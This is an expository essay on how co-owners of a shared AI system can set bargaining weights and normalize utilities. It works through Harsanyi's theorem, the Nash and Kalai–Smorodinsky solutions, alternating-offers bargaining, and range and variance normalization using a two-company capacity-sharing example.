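# Choosing bargaining weights and normalizing utilities for an AI with several owners

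## What must be settled before one AI can serve several owners?

Several people, companies or states can own one AI system together, and they will seldom want exactly the same things from it. When their wishes conflict, someone has to decide how much each owner's goals count. The standard way to express this decision is to give each owner a weight. Each owner's utility (a number for how good that owner considers an outcome) is multiplied by their weight, and the AI aims for the largest sum. Choosing the weights is a bargaining problem. It also involves a measurement problem, because utility has no natural unit. Halving the unit used for one owner's utility doubles the numbers, which has the same effect as doubling that owner's weight. A rule that fixes the units is called a normalization.

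*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers owners ranging from a couple with a domestic robot to companies and two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system together. The technical literature mostly calls such owners "principals". If they cannot agree on what the system should do, each may get its own instead. The couple's robots could then come into conflict, and Critch feared that the nations would enter an arms race, with less time for either side to check that its system is safe. So the owners will share a system only if the terms attract all of them.

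### Utilities and their scales

An owner's "utilities" here are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the owner always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine these numbers. If an owner ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, the ranking does not settle whether the owner would take the middling outcome for certain or a coin toss between the other two, and an AI that acts under uncertainty constantly faces choices like that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that utilities exist if the owner's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms.

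The axioms are fairly mild. The owner must be able to rank all lotteries consistently. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the independence axiom as the requirement that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else.

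All the methods that follow will use the same example. Companies A and B jointly own an AI that runs on one unit of computing capacity. A gets a share x for its own projects and B gets the remaining 1−x. A's utility is x. B's utility is √(1−x), the square root of its share, so each additional bit of capacity is worth less to B than the one before. A finds half the capacity for certain as good as a coin toss for all or nothing. B would accept as little as a quarter for certain in place of the same coin toss, since √¼ = ½.

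Rewriting B's utility as 10√(1−x) + 3 changes none of B's choices between lotteries; B is still indifferent between a quarter for certain and the coin toss. More generally, the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that if u is an adequate utility function for someone, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. We can therefore choose the zero and the unit freely.

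When the AI adds utilities, the choice of zero doesn't affect which option has the highest total, because the extra 3 raises every total equally, but the choice of unit can. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains that different people's utilities can be added only if they are in the same units, though their zero points need not match. Utility differences can be compared within one person. The step from P to P′ is bigger than the step from Q to Q′ if the person prefers an even chance of P′ or Q to an even chance of Q′ or P. No similar test can compare A's steps with B's, because neither company's choices among its own lotteries reveal anything about the other's scale.

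### What the owners can get

If we plot A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, each way of running the AI is a point, and these points form the feasible set. In the example, the splits trace an outward-bulging curve from (0, 1), where B has everything, through (0.5, 0.71) and (0.75, 0.5), to (1, 0), where A has everything. Points below the curve are also feasible because the AI can leave capacity idle.

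The square root makes the set convex here, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In other problems, the outcomes may be few and indivisible, such as which company's product launches first, and randomization is then needed to fill the gaps. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assume that the AI can draw one of several policies at the start, with chosen probabilities, and follow it from then on. Each owner's expected utility is then the probability-weighted average of its utilities under those policies, so mixing two policies can reach any point on the line between them. Mixing can be worse than splitting, however. A coin toss for all the capacity gives the two companies expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), whereas an even split gives (0.5, 0.71), which is better for B and no worse for A.

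The upper-right edge, where neither owner can gain without the other losing, is the Pareto frontier. It seems obvious that the owners should end up there, and Critch gave a practical reason as well in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Each owner has a fallback, which is what it would do if the talks failed, and neither can be certain of the other's. A plan short of the frontier may therefore give one owner less than its fallback. That owner would then reject the plan, even though a small improvement, at no loss to the other owner, would have saved the deal.

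The two fallbacks together form the disagreement point. In the example both are 0 unless stated otherwise, so without a deal neither company gets any useful capacity. Every split from x = 0 to x = 1 is efficient and at least as good for both companies as no deal, so the fallbacks don't rule out any of them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the classic answer to what objective the AI should have if its owners want it to land on the frontier. The version that Greaves states has three conditions. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected-utility axioms. The overall ranking, here the AI's, obeys them too. And if every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking agrees, strictly so if anyone has a strict preference. It follows that the overall ranking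 goes by the sum of the individuals' expected utilities, provided that each person's utility function is chosen suitably from the many that fit their ranking. This choice sets the weights, since picking a function ten times as large is the same as giving that person ten times the weight.

Critch and Russell restate the result for a machine with several principals, in what they call the Polytope Lemma. If the owners share the same beliefs about what each policy would bring about, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, for some fixed weights of zero or more. (Owners who disagree about the facts generally need weights that shift as evidence comes in.)

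The proof is geometric, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. If A's utility has weight v and B's has weight w, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the line is steeper the larger v is compared with w. As the line moves outwards, the last point it touches in the feasible set is the one an AI with those weights would choose. Conversely, because the set is convex, every point on the frontier has a line through it with the entire feasible set on one side, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the point is best. This would fail if the set had a dent, since a point at the bottom of a dent maximizes no weighted sum.

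An AI that gives B zero weight has no reason to avoid wasting capacity that A cannot use, so its choices can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal in the strict sense. Giving both owners positive weights avoids this problem.

Critch told Filan that the theorem was at first a little counterintuitive, because there ought to be many sensible ways to combine preferences, yet a lot of the ones that had felt different turned out to be weighted sums. Critch reads the theorem as a description, not a recommendation, which seems right because it covers a very wide range of compromises. A split that leaves B one ten-thousandth of the capacity satisfies it just as well as an even one. As Peitler and Schlag (2024) remark in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Harsanyi "does not identify the weights".

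### Which weights a split implies

For the two companies the link between splits and weights takes one line of calculus. The AI maximizes

v·x + w·√(1−x).

Moving a sliver of capacity from B to A raises A's utility by the size of the sliver and lowers B's by that size divided by 2√(1−x). At the best split the weighted gain and the weighted loss cancel, so v = w / (2√(1−x)). The implied weight ratio of B to A is therefore

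w/v = 2√(1−x).

| A's share x | A's utility | B's utility | Implied weight ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 (or anything higher) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor urges readers to learn the proof of the general result because it lets them work out from an outcome alone how much each party counted. The formula also gives the outcome from the weights. For a ratio r of up to 2, B's share is (r/2)², and above 2 B gets everything.

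Equal weights give A three quarters of the capacity and B one quarter, but rescaling either company's utility function changes this split without changing the company's preferences. If B submits 10√(1−x) instead of √(1−x), equal weights on the submitted functions amount to giving B ten times A's weight on the old scale, and B gets everything. If A instead submits 10x and B keeps √(1−x), B has a tenth of A's weight on the old scale and gets 0.25% of the capacity.

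So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. Greaves makes the general point that utilities derived from each person's separate ranking of lotteries provide no standard of comparison between people, and their sum is not even well defined. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes in its survey of the foundations that in Harsanyi's form the comparison enters through the weights. The 1.41 in the second row of the table likewise depends on the scales x and √(1−x), so it does not mean that B counts 41% more than A. If B's utility were measured in a unit a tenth the size, the number would be 0.141 for the same split.

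### The search for a common unit

One approach is to look for a unit of utility that both owners must accept. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to see how their units relate. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this complaint in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and try to supply one. They start with money, in the simple case where an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much that person already has, and generalize to any standard change in the state of the world that comes in doses. If a dose of size t raises everybody's utility by exactly t, from any starting point, the change is a common unit and the utilities count as comparable. They then prove that a planner who uses only such comparisons, and otherwise keeps to the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's social choice theory, must add the utilities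 up.

For preferences over lotteries, several well-known rules differ only in the dose they use as a unit. If a dose shifts a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the choice of prizes. If it shifts probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utility has the same range. If it multiplies each lottery's distance from the worst prize by a common factor, the planner maximizes the product of people's gains over that prize, which is closely related to Nash's bargaining rule.

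This clarifies the problem more than it solves it. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among several common units requires further economic or normative considerations. They also show that no common unit can exist unless some change would please everybody. In the example of the two companies, if we consider only non-random splits that use all the capacity, any change that helps A hurts B, so there is no common unit. If some capacity may sit idle, there are infinitely many. A dose that adds t to A's share and t to the square root of B's share works for the original scales. If B's utility is 10 times larger, a dose that adds t to A's share and only t/10 to the square root of B's share works equally well.

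### What builders do now

People who build AI agents for several users mostly take the weights as given. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model one language-model agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' utilities within rules on privacy and precedence. Each weight is "an externally specified priority weight". The researchers test whether models comply with explicit policies of this sort, and leave the general problem of combining preferences under differing weights to future work.

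*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) computes the weights from each user's authority level in the organization. An increasing function turns each level into a number, which is divided by the total so that the weights sum to one. The core goals of the highest-ranking users become hard constraints. But making the weights sum to one doesn't put the users' utilities in the same units. The authority levels also still come from outside the method. That is reasonable inside a firm, where someone has the right to draw the organization chart, but co-owners have no such chart. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to independent principals, assumes that no one has the authority to decide for the others. Decisions then require mutual agreement, an arbitration policy agreed in advance, or an arbiter whom all sides accept.

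Scales get less attention than weights. One exception is *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of importance scores for features of an outcome. The method treats each list as a vector, scales it to length one, and averages the vectors with equal weight. The paper notes that adding preferences requires a common normalization, and that each list could instead be scaled to sum to one. Suppose one stakeholder cares about a single criterion and another cares equally about two. Their lists are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) if each sums to one, but (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) if each has length one, which raises the second stakeholder's scores by 41% relative to the first's.

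### Two routes

Owners with no one above them to set the weights can proceed in two ways. The first is to bargain before setting the weights. They choose a point on the frontier by a rule that gives the same answer whatever units they use, then read the weights off the slope there. If A and B settle on an even split, they give the AI a weight ratio of 1.41. Multiplying B's utility numbers by ten would change the ratio to 0.141 but not what the AI does.

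However, the weights are specific to the bargaining problem from which the owners derive them. Any single choice on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the owners' utilities, as the sliding line shows, but a rule that makes choices across many problems need not maximize the same sum each time. Peitler and Schlag observe that the two best-known bargaining rules, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, cannot be understood as maximizing a single social preference that obeys the expected-utility axioms. If the companies bought more capacity or lost some, they might have to derive their weights again.

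The other route is to normalize first, by fixing every owner's unit with a common rule, and then add the utilities. Peitler and Schlag complete Harsanyi's theorem this way. They add axioms, including one that the result must not depend on who holds which preferences, until the only possibility left is an unweighted sum in which each person's worst option counts as 0 and best option as 1. The owners must then agree on the set of options from which the worst and best are taken. Under the axioms, this set is either the options actually available or every option conceivable in that setting, depending on which of Arrow's conditions one relaxes.

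## How do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions turn a bargain into weights?

A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible point. Owners who want to bargain first and set the weights afterwards need such a rule, and two have dominated the literature. John Nash proposed one in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Howard Raiffa proposed the other in 1953, but it is named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, who found axioms that only it satisfies in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

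The two proposals had different purposes. Nash wanted to work out what two highly rational people, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, should expect from a deal. According to Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Raiffa was describing how an impartial arbiter might settle the bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that both interpretations, as prediction and as arbitration, are still in use, and that an axiom may suit one application and not another. Owners writing an AI's objective are closer to the arbiter. But they can't ignore what bargaining would be predicted to produce, since an owner who expects to do better by haggling has little reason to accept an arbiter's rule.

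### The largest product of gains

Write dA and dB for the two fallbacks. Among the feasible points that leave neither owner below its fallback, the Nash solution is the one with the largest value of

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB).

Companies A and B both have a fallback of 0, so the product of their gains is x√(1−x). Moving one hundredth of the capacity from B to A, starting from an even split, raises A's gain by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51. B's gain falls by only about 1%, because a small percentage change in a number changes its square root by about half that percentage. The product therefore rises, and it keeps rising until A has two thirds of the capacity, where a further small transfer would raise A's gain and cut B's by the same percentage. The utilities there are 0.667 and 0.577. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gets the same figures for a pie shared by a risk-neutral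 and a risk-averse agent, and Kıbrıs gets them for a tariff that the European Union negotiates with a candidate country.

B gets only a third because its utility is curved. If B's utility were proportional to capacity, as A's is, the split would be even. Kıbrıs cites a general theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under the Nash rule, an agent's payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. B's curved utility makes it risk-averse, so it is badly placed to hold out for more when the talks might fail.

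### Why the axioms force the product

Nash derived the product by listing four properties a solution should have and showing that no other rule has them all. Pareto optimality requires the chosen point to lie on the frontier. Symmetry requires equal gains whenever swapping the owners leaves the problem unchanged, which is how Nash expressed equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or unit of an owner's utility doesn't change which outcome is chosen. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed property, means that the rule must still choose the same option if other options are removed.

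Roth reports that Pareto optimality can be replaced with a seemingly weaker axiom, that every owner does strictly better than its fallback. Pareto optimality then follows from it and the other axioms. All the axioms concern only utilities, so, as Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same answer, however different they are physically.

The proof is short. Put each owner's zero at its fallback, and choose the units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this. No feasible point can now lie above the line uA + uB = 2. If one did, the straight segment from (1, 1) to that point would be feasible too, because the set is convex, and a short way along it the product would exceed 1. (Close to (1, 1), the change in the product is roughly the sum of the changes in the two utilities.)

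So the feasible set lies on or below the line, and we can enclose it in a square that has one side on the line and is symmetric between the two owners. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the solution to be (1, 1). The actual set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is the solution there too.

### Weights as inverse gains

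The line in this proof also supplies the weights. In the rescaled units, the solution maximizes the plain sum uA + uB. To return to the original units, we divide each owner's utility by its gain at the solution, gA or gB, and find that the Nash point maximizes

uA/gA + uB/gB.

Each owner's weight is therefore 1 divided by its gain over its fallback. A's weight is 1/0.667 = 1.5 and B's is 1/0.577 = 1.73. The ratio of B's weight to A's is 1.155, which matches the slope formula 2√(1−x).

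The owner who gains least in its own units counts most per unit. This can't be a preference for whoever is worse off, because the size of a gain depends on an arbitrary unit. The owners don't have to normalize their utilities first, because the weights cancel the choice of unit. If an owner picks a unit that makes its gain ten times as large, its weight becomes a tenth as large.

In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and they have no money. Nash lists what each item is worth to each of them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill then gains 12 in his units and Jack gains 5 in his. The weights are inversely proportional to these gains, so Jack's weight is 12/5 = 2.4 times Bill's.

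The item values and these weights are enough to reconstruct the whole trade. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack. Jack's value counts as 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, so Bill gets the knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, which counts as 2.4, so Jack gets it. Any ratio of Jack's weight to Bill's between 2 and 3 would lead to the same trade, because the solution is at a corner of the frontier, where lines with a range of slopes can touch the frontier without crossing it.

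The owners can't use inverse gains to find the bargain, however, because they don't know their gains until they have solved the bargaining problem. Suppose A and B used their gains from an even split, 0.5 and 0.71. B's weight would then be 0.71 times A's, and an AI with those weights would give A 87.5% of the capacity. The Nash point is the only one at which weighting the owners by their inverse gains leads the AI to choose the same point.

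### Equal fractions of the best case

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on what each owner could at most hope for. Let bA be the highest utility A can get while B still does at least as well as its fallback, and define bB in the same way. Together they form the ideal point, which is usually out of reach. The solution is the frontier point at which

(uA − dA)/(bA − dA) = (uB − dB)/(bB − dB).

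On the graph, this means walking from the disagreement point straight towards the ideal point and stopping at the frontier.

Either company could have all the capacity, so the ideal point is (1, 1) and the condition becomes x = √(1−x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x = 0.618. Each company gets 61.8% of its greatest possible gain. B has 38% of the capacity, compared with 33% under Nash. The implied weight ratio is 2 × 0.618 = 1.236.

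Garrido-Merchán describes this as protection for the risk-averse side, but the protection is only partial. If B's utility were proportional to its capacity, B would get half under either rule. B's curved utility reduces its share of the capacity by 17 percentage points under Nash and 12 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

Here too the choice of units doesn't affect the result. If B's utility numbers were ten times as large, its gain and its greatest possible gain would both be ten times as large, and the fraction would stay the same. Roth lists this scale invariance among the axioms that characterize the rule, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that the rule gives it up. In effect, the rule normalizes each owner's utility, with the fallback at 0 and the best case at 1. It then makes the normalized utilities equal instead of maximizing their sum, which would give A three quarters of the capacity.

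Kalai and Smorodinsky keep Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replace independence with monotonicity. Roth uses a version of monotonicity, sufficient for two owners, in which no owner may end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

The proof that these axioms force the solution starts with a symmetric problem smaller than the real one and expands it, whereas Nash's proof starts with a larger one and cuts it down. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), and let (k, k) be the highest feasible point on the diagonal. Capacity can sit idle, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible, and so is the entire kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). If the owners had only the kite, symmetry and Pareto optimality would pick (k, k). The real set contains the kite and has the same ideal point,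 so by monotonicity neither owner gets less than k. Neither can get more, because (k, k) is on the frontier and any gain for one would push the other below k.

### Should an owner whose best case improves get more?

The two special axioms, independence and monotonicity, are incompatible. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers all solutions that are symmetric, scale-invariant and at least weakly Pareto-optimal (no other plan is better for everybody at once). Among them, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

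Three changes to the companies' situation show what is at stake.

- A licence forbids A to use more than 70% of the capacity.
- Engineers find a way to reuse A's intermediate results, so that B reaches a utility of 0.55 even when A's projects take up the whole machine. The companies can also randomize between this plan and the others.
- The companies buy a second unit of capacity. A's utility is still the amount it gets, and B's is still the square root of its amount.

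| Situation | Nash: utilities of A and B | Nash: weight ratio, B to A | Kalai–Smorodinsky: utilities of A and B | Kalai–Smorodinsky: weight ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.667, 0.577 | 1.155 | 0.618, 0.618 | 1.236 |
| Licence for A | 0.667, 0.577 | 1.155 | 0.497, 0.709 | 1.42 |
| Reuse of results | 1, 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.690, 0.690 | 2.22 |
| Second unit | 1.333, 0.816 | 1.63 | 1.236, 0.874 | 1.75 |

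Neither rule would have given A more than 70%, so the licence rules out nothing that the companies would have done. It doesn't change the Nash outcome, but under Kalai–Smorodinsky A's share of the capacity falls by 12 percentage points because A's best case is now worse. Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people regard a plan as the fair choice from a large set, they should be willing to promise not to pursue options outside some smaller set that contains it, and that this promise turns the large problem into the small one. A defender of Kalai–Smorodinsky can reply that the options nobody will choose still show how much each side is giving up. Kıbrıs writes that the supposed irrelevance of these options is controversial, and prefers the neutral name "contraction independence".

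Monotonicity is meant for cases like the reuse of results. Under Nash, B's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.55 after the discovery, even though B could have had 0.7 with A still at 0.667. B would therefore be better off under Nash if the engineers did not report the discovery, whereas under Kalai–Smorodinsky both companies gain from it. A jointly owned AI will go through many technical improvements, and a rule that leaves one owner worse off after some of them gives that owner a reason to obstruct them.

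But the guarantee covers only improvements that leave the ideal point unchanged, and many improvements will raise somebody's best case. Suppose the regulator lifts the licence. A's best case rises from 0.7 to 1, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky B's utility drops from 0.709 to 0.618. An owner whose best case improves therefore gets more at the other's expense. Both rules give the owners some motive to manipulate which outcomes are feasible, and here B has good reason to lobby for the licence.

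The case for calling Kalai–Smorodinsky fair is that better options should bring a better result. Treutlein (2023) rejects this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which asks how agents that cannot communicate might still reach a compromise. For Treutlein, fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally or according to power, and an equal split makes sense only if there is a common currency worth the same to both. Nash's paper includes such a case, in which money serves as each bargainer's utility and the solution gives both the same monetary profit. Arbitrary utilities provide no common currency. This objection seems right, but it applies as much to any claim that Nash's product is fair as it does to equal fractions.

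Treutlein's preference for Nash therefore has to rest on its axioms, its support from models of haggling, and its prominence. Google Scholar searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash as for Kalai–Smorodinsky, which makes Nash the likelier focal point, a choice that people converge on without talking. Treutlein admits that some of this may be a founder's effect, since Nash's solution came first and Nash is more famous. Prominence matters much less to companies that can negotiate directly.

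Adding a second unit of capacity raises both weight ratios by 41%, even though the companies' preferences haven't changed and both rules still divide the total in the same proportions. An AI that kept the old Nash ratio of 1.155 would give the entire new unit to A and leave B with a third of a unit, so the owners would have to recalculate the weights.

Sometimes the weights don't determine a single bargain. When the engineers can reuse A's results, the frontier becomes a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.55), and at the Kalai–Smorodinsky weight ratio of 2.22 every point on that line has the same weighted total. Treutlein mentions that maximizing a weighted sum can select an entire flat part of the frontier.

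Bill and Jack have the same problem. If lotteries are allowed, Bill's greatest possible gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5, and to give each the same fraction of his greatest gain, Jack must keep the knife with a probability of about 14%. The weight ratio at that point is exactly 3, so the weights alone don't determine who gets the knife. In such cases, the owners have to give the AI the agreed point or lottery along with the weights.

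### Three or more owners

Nash's rule works for any number of owners. The AI maximizes the product of all their gains, and each owner's weight is still the inverse of that owner's gain. Suppose a third company, C, joins and all three settle on the Nash solution. If A and B then renegotiate with C's utility held fixed, they have no reason to change anything, because C's gain is a constant factor in the product. Treutlein calls this property multilateral stability, finds it very appealing, and reports a theorem by Terje Lensberg that it can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's axioms.

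The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does much worse. In an example adapted from Roth, the AI can carry out only one of two projects. The first is worth 1 to B and C and nothing to A, and the second is worth 1 to A and C and nothing to B. Each company's fallback utility is 0. Every efficient plan is a lottery between the two projects, so C always gets 1. Nash's rule chooses each project with probability 0.5, which gives A, B and C expected utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

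Each company's highest possible utility is 1, so Kalai–Smorodinsky requires the three utilities to be equal. But in any lottery over the projects and no deal, C's utility is the sum of A's and B's, so the three can be equal only if all are 0, and the rule selects the disagreement point. If the owners can destroy part of C's benefit, they reach 0.5 each, although C could have had 1 without reducing A's or B's utility.

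Roth proved that for three or more owners no rule combines Pareto optimality, symmetry and monotonicity. To see why, suppose the three companies could instead divide a total utility of 2 in any way, with at most 1 for each. This problem is symmetric, so each gets 2/3. But it contains the two-project problem and has the same ideal point, so monotonicity requires that C get at least the 1 it had before, which is more than 2/3. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows that, for three or more owners, strict efficiency and monotonicity are incompatible even without symmetry.

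Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, weakens the conditions enough for a unique efficient rule to exist. This rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. With the two projects, A and B each get 0.5 and C gets 1, as under Nash. Treutlein lists a more recent set of axioms for the many-player case, one of which guarantees each of n players at least 1/n of its best case. He finds them much more contrived than Nash's. A consortium that likes the idea of equal fractions would do better with a version like Imai's, because the original Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can waste a large part of what the AI could do for its members.

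### Haggling, patience and bargaining power

Nash's rule also has support from a model of the bargaining process that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing a division, and the other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Without some pressure to settle, neither would ever need to give in. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) study one version in which this pressure comes from the players' impatience and another in which it comes from the risk that the talks break down. Each version has only one perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player would want to depart at any stage of the game. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, its outcome approaches the Nash solution.

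We can check this for A and B. Suppose the talks survive each refusal with probability q and otherwise end for good, with both companies at 0. Whoever proposes will offer the other side just enough to make accepting as good as refusing. Let a be the share A keeps when A proposes, and a′ the share A receives when B proposes. A is indifferent if a′ = qa, and B is indifferent if √(1−a) = q√(1−a′). Squaring the second equation and inserting the first gives 1 − a = q²(1 − qa), and therefore

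a = (1 + q)/(1 + q + q²).

If half of all refusals end the talks, A gets 86% of the capacity when it proposes first and 43% when B does. If the talks survive 90% of refusals, the figures are 70% and 63%, and at 99% they are 67.0% and 66.3%. As the survival chance rises, the advantage of going first shrinks and both figures approach two thirds, which is A's share in the Nash split.

The product appears because of the two indifference conditions. Let a be A's utility when A proposes and b be B's utility when B proposes. A's proposal then gives the companies a and qb, while B's gives them qa and b. The two proposals are therefore different points on the frontier with the same product of gains, qab, and the point with the highest product lies between them. As q approaches 1, both proposals converge to that point.

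In the version with impatience, a more patient owner has more bargaining power. Suppose A loses 1% of the utility it is waiting for with each round of delay. If B also loses 1%, A gets 67% of the capacity as first proposer. If B loses 2%, A gets 80%, and the implied weight ratio of B to A falls from 1.15 to 0.88, even though B values capacity as much as before. Treutlein remarks that a player who discounts the future more steeply has a weaker position, which Nash's formula can reflect by giving the two gains unequal exponents. Garrido-Merchán warns that a negotiation result "reports almost nothing" without the protocol and the discount factor.

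According to Binmore and colleagues, the utilities in Nash's formula must reflect whatever makes the parties want to settle. If A and B fear a breakdown, the utilities should reflect their attitudes to risk, and B's square root, which came from choices between lotteries, is the right function. If they want to avoid delay, the utilities should describe how much capacity each would give up for an earlier deal. These functions could be quite different, which would change the Nash split.

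The support is also stronger for two owners than for many. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's axioms extend to n players but no model of haggling among n players has become standard. Rasmusen offers a simple model in which all players choose at the same time how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk of breakdown. In its only equilibrium, the players split equally, except that more risk-averse players get less.

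Other models lead to other rules. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) looks for the bargaining outcomes that a society can most easily sustain as a norm when agents can depart from the norm at a cost. The answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology. An owner who uses haggling to justify Nash's weights should therefore be ready to explain why the alternating-offers model fits the talks the owners would have.

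## Do range and variance normalization give owners an equal say?

Owners who normalize their utility functions before adding them don't need to negotiate weights, because the normalization rule also sets the weights. But they have to decide which property of the utility functions the rule should make equal, and the two main candidates are the range and the variance.

Range normalization replaces an owner's utility u with

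(u − min u) / (max u − min u),

where min u and max u are the owner's utilities for its worst and best options. Every owner's scale then runs from 0 to 1, and an AI that adds up the results follows a rule called relative utilitarianism. In the running example, A's utility x and B's utility √(1−x) already run from 0 to 1, so nothing changes. The companies' weights are equal, and A gets 75% of the capacity.

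Variance normalization replaces u with

(u − mean u) / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of u, the square root of its variance, and it measures how far u typically is from its mean. Subtracting the mean doesn't change what the AI chooses, but dividing by σ gives every owner's utilities the same spread. To calculate the mean and σ, the owners need a probability distribution over the options.

If they treat every split as equally likely, A's utility has a variance of 1/12. B's has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18, which is smaller because B is fairly well off under most splits. To make the variances equal, the rule gives B √(18/12) ≈ 1.22 times A's weight. B therefore gets (√(18/12)/2)² = 37.5% of the capacity, and A gets 62.5%.

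If the owners instead consider only their two favourite outcomes, everything for A and everything for B, each company's utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variances are equal, and A gets 75% again, so changing only the distribution moves an eighth of the machine from one company to the other.

### The axioms behind range normalization

Kenneth Arrow proved that a few plausible conditions on how to combine people's preferences cannot all hold. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has the same name as Nash's most disputed axiom but a different meaning. It requires the overall ranking of the available options to depend only on people's preferences among those options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) avoid the impossibility by weakening Arrow's conditions, mainly by dropping the requirement that the overall ranking ignore how strongly people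 prefer one option to another. The only rule that satisfies their weaker axioms is the sum of range-normalized utilities.

Their version requires only that redundant options not matter. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everyone. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends this condition to decisions under uncertainty by requiring that preferences over redundant acts not affect the ranking of the other acts.

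*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler derivation from similar axioms. It starts with Harsanyi's weighted sum, with everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and works out how the weights could still vary with people's preferences. Its separability axiom lets the ratio of two people's weights depend only on those two people's preferences. With three or more people, this means each person's weight depends only on their own preferences, so nobody can get extra weight for holding a minority view.

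The invariance axiom then keeps the weights fixed when someone changes their mind about a redundant option. We can turn any set of preferences into any other by changing a person's mind about one option at a time. By separability, we can choose the other people's preferences so that the option is redundant at each step. A person's weight therefore can't depend on their preferences, which rules out giving less weight to people with bad taste. Anonymity, the requirement to treat people alike, makes these constant weights equal.

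Börgers and Choo's proof requires more than six times as many options as people and at least three people, so it doesn't cover A and B on their own. Peitler and Schlag need only 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people, or eight for two companies. Börgers and Choo also present their axioms as a description of what a planner's choices might reveal, and say it is irrelevant to their purpose whether the axioms are ethically attractive.

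Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires the overall ranking to treat two options as equally good if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everyone else is indifferent. To measure strength, they match each option to a lottery between a person's best and worst outcomes that is equally good for that person. The strength of the person's preference between two options is the difference between the two lotteries' chances of the best outcome.

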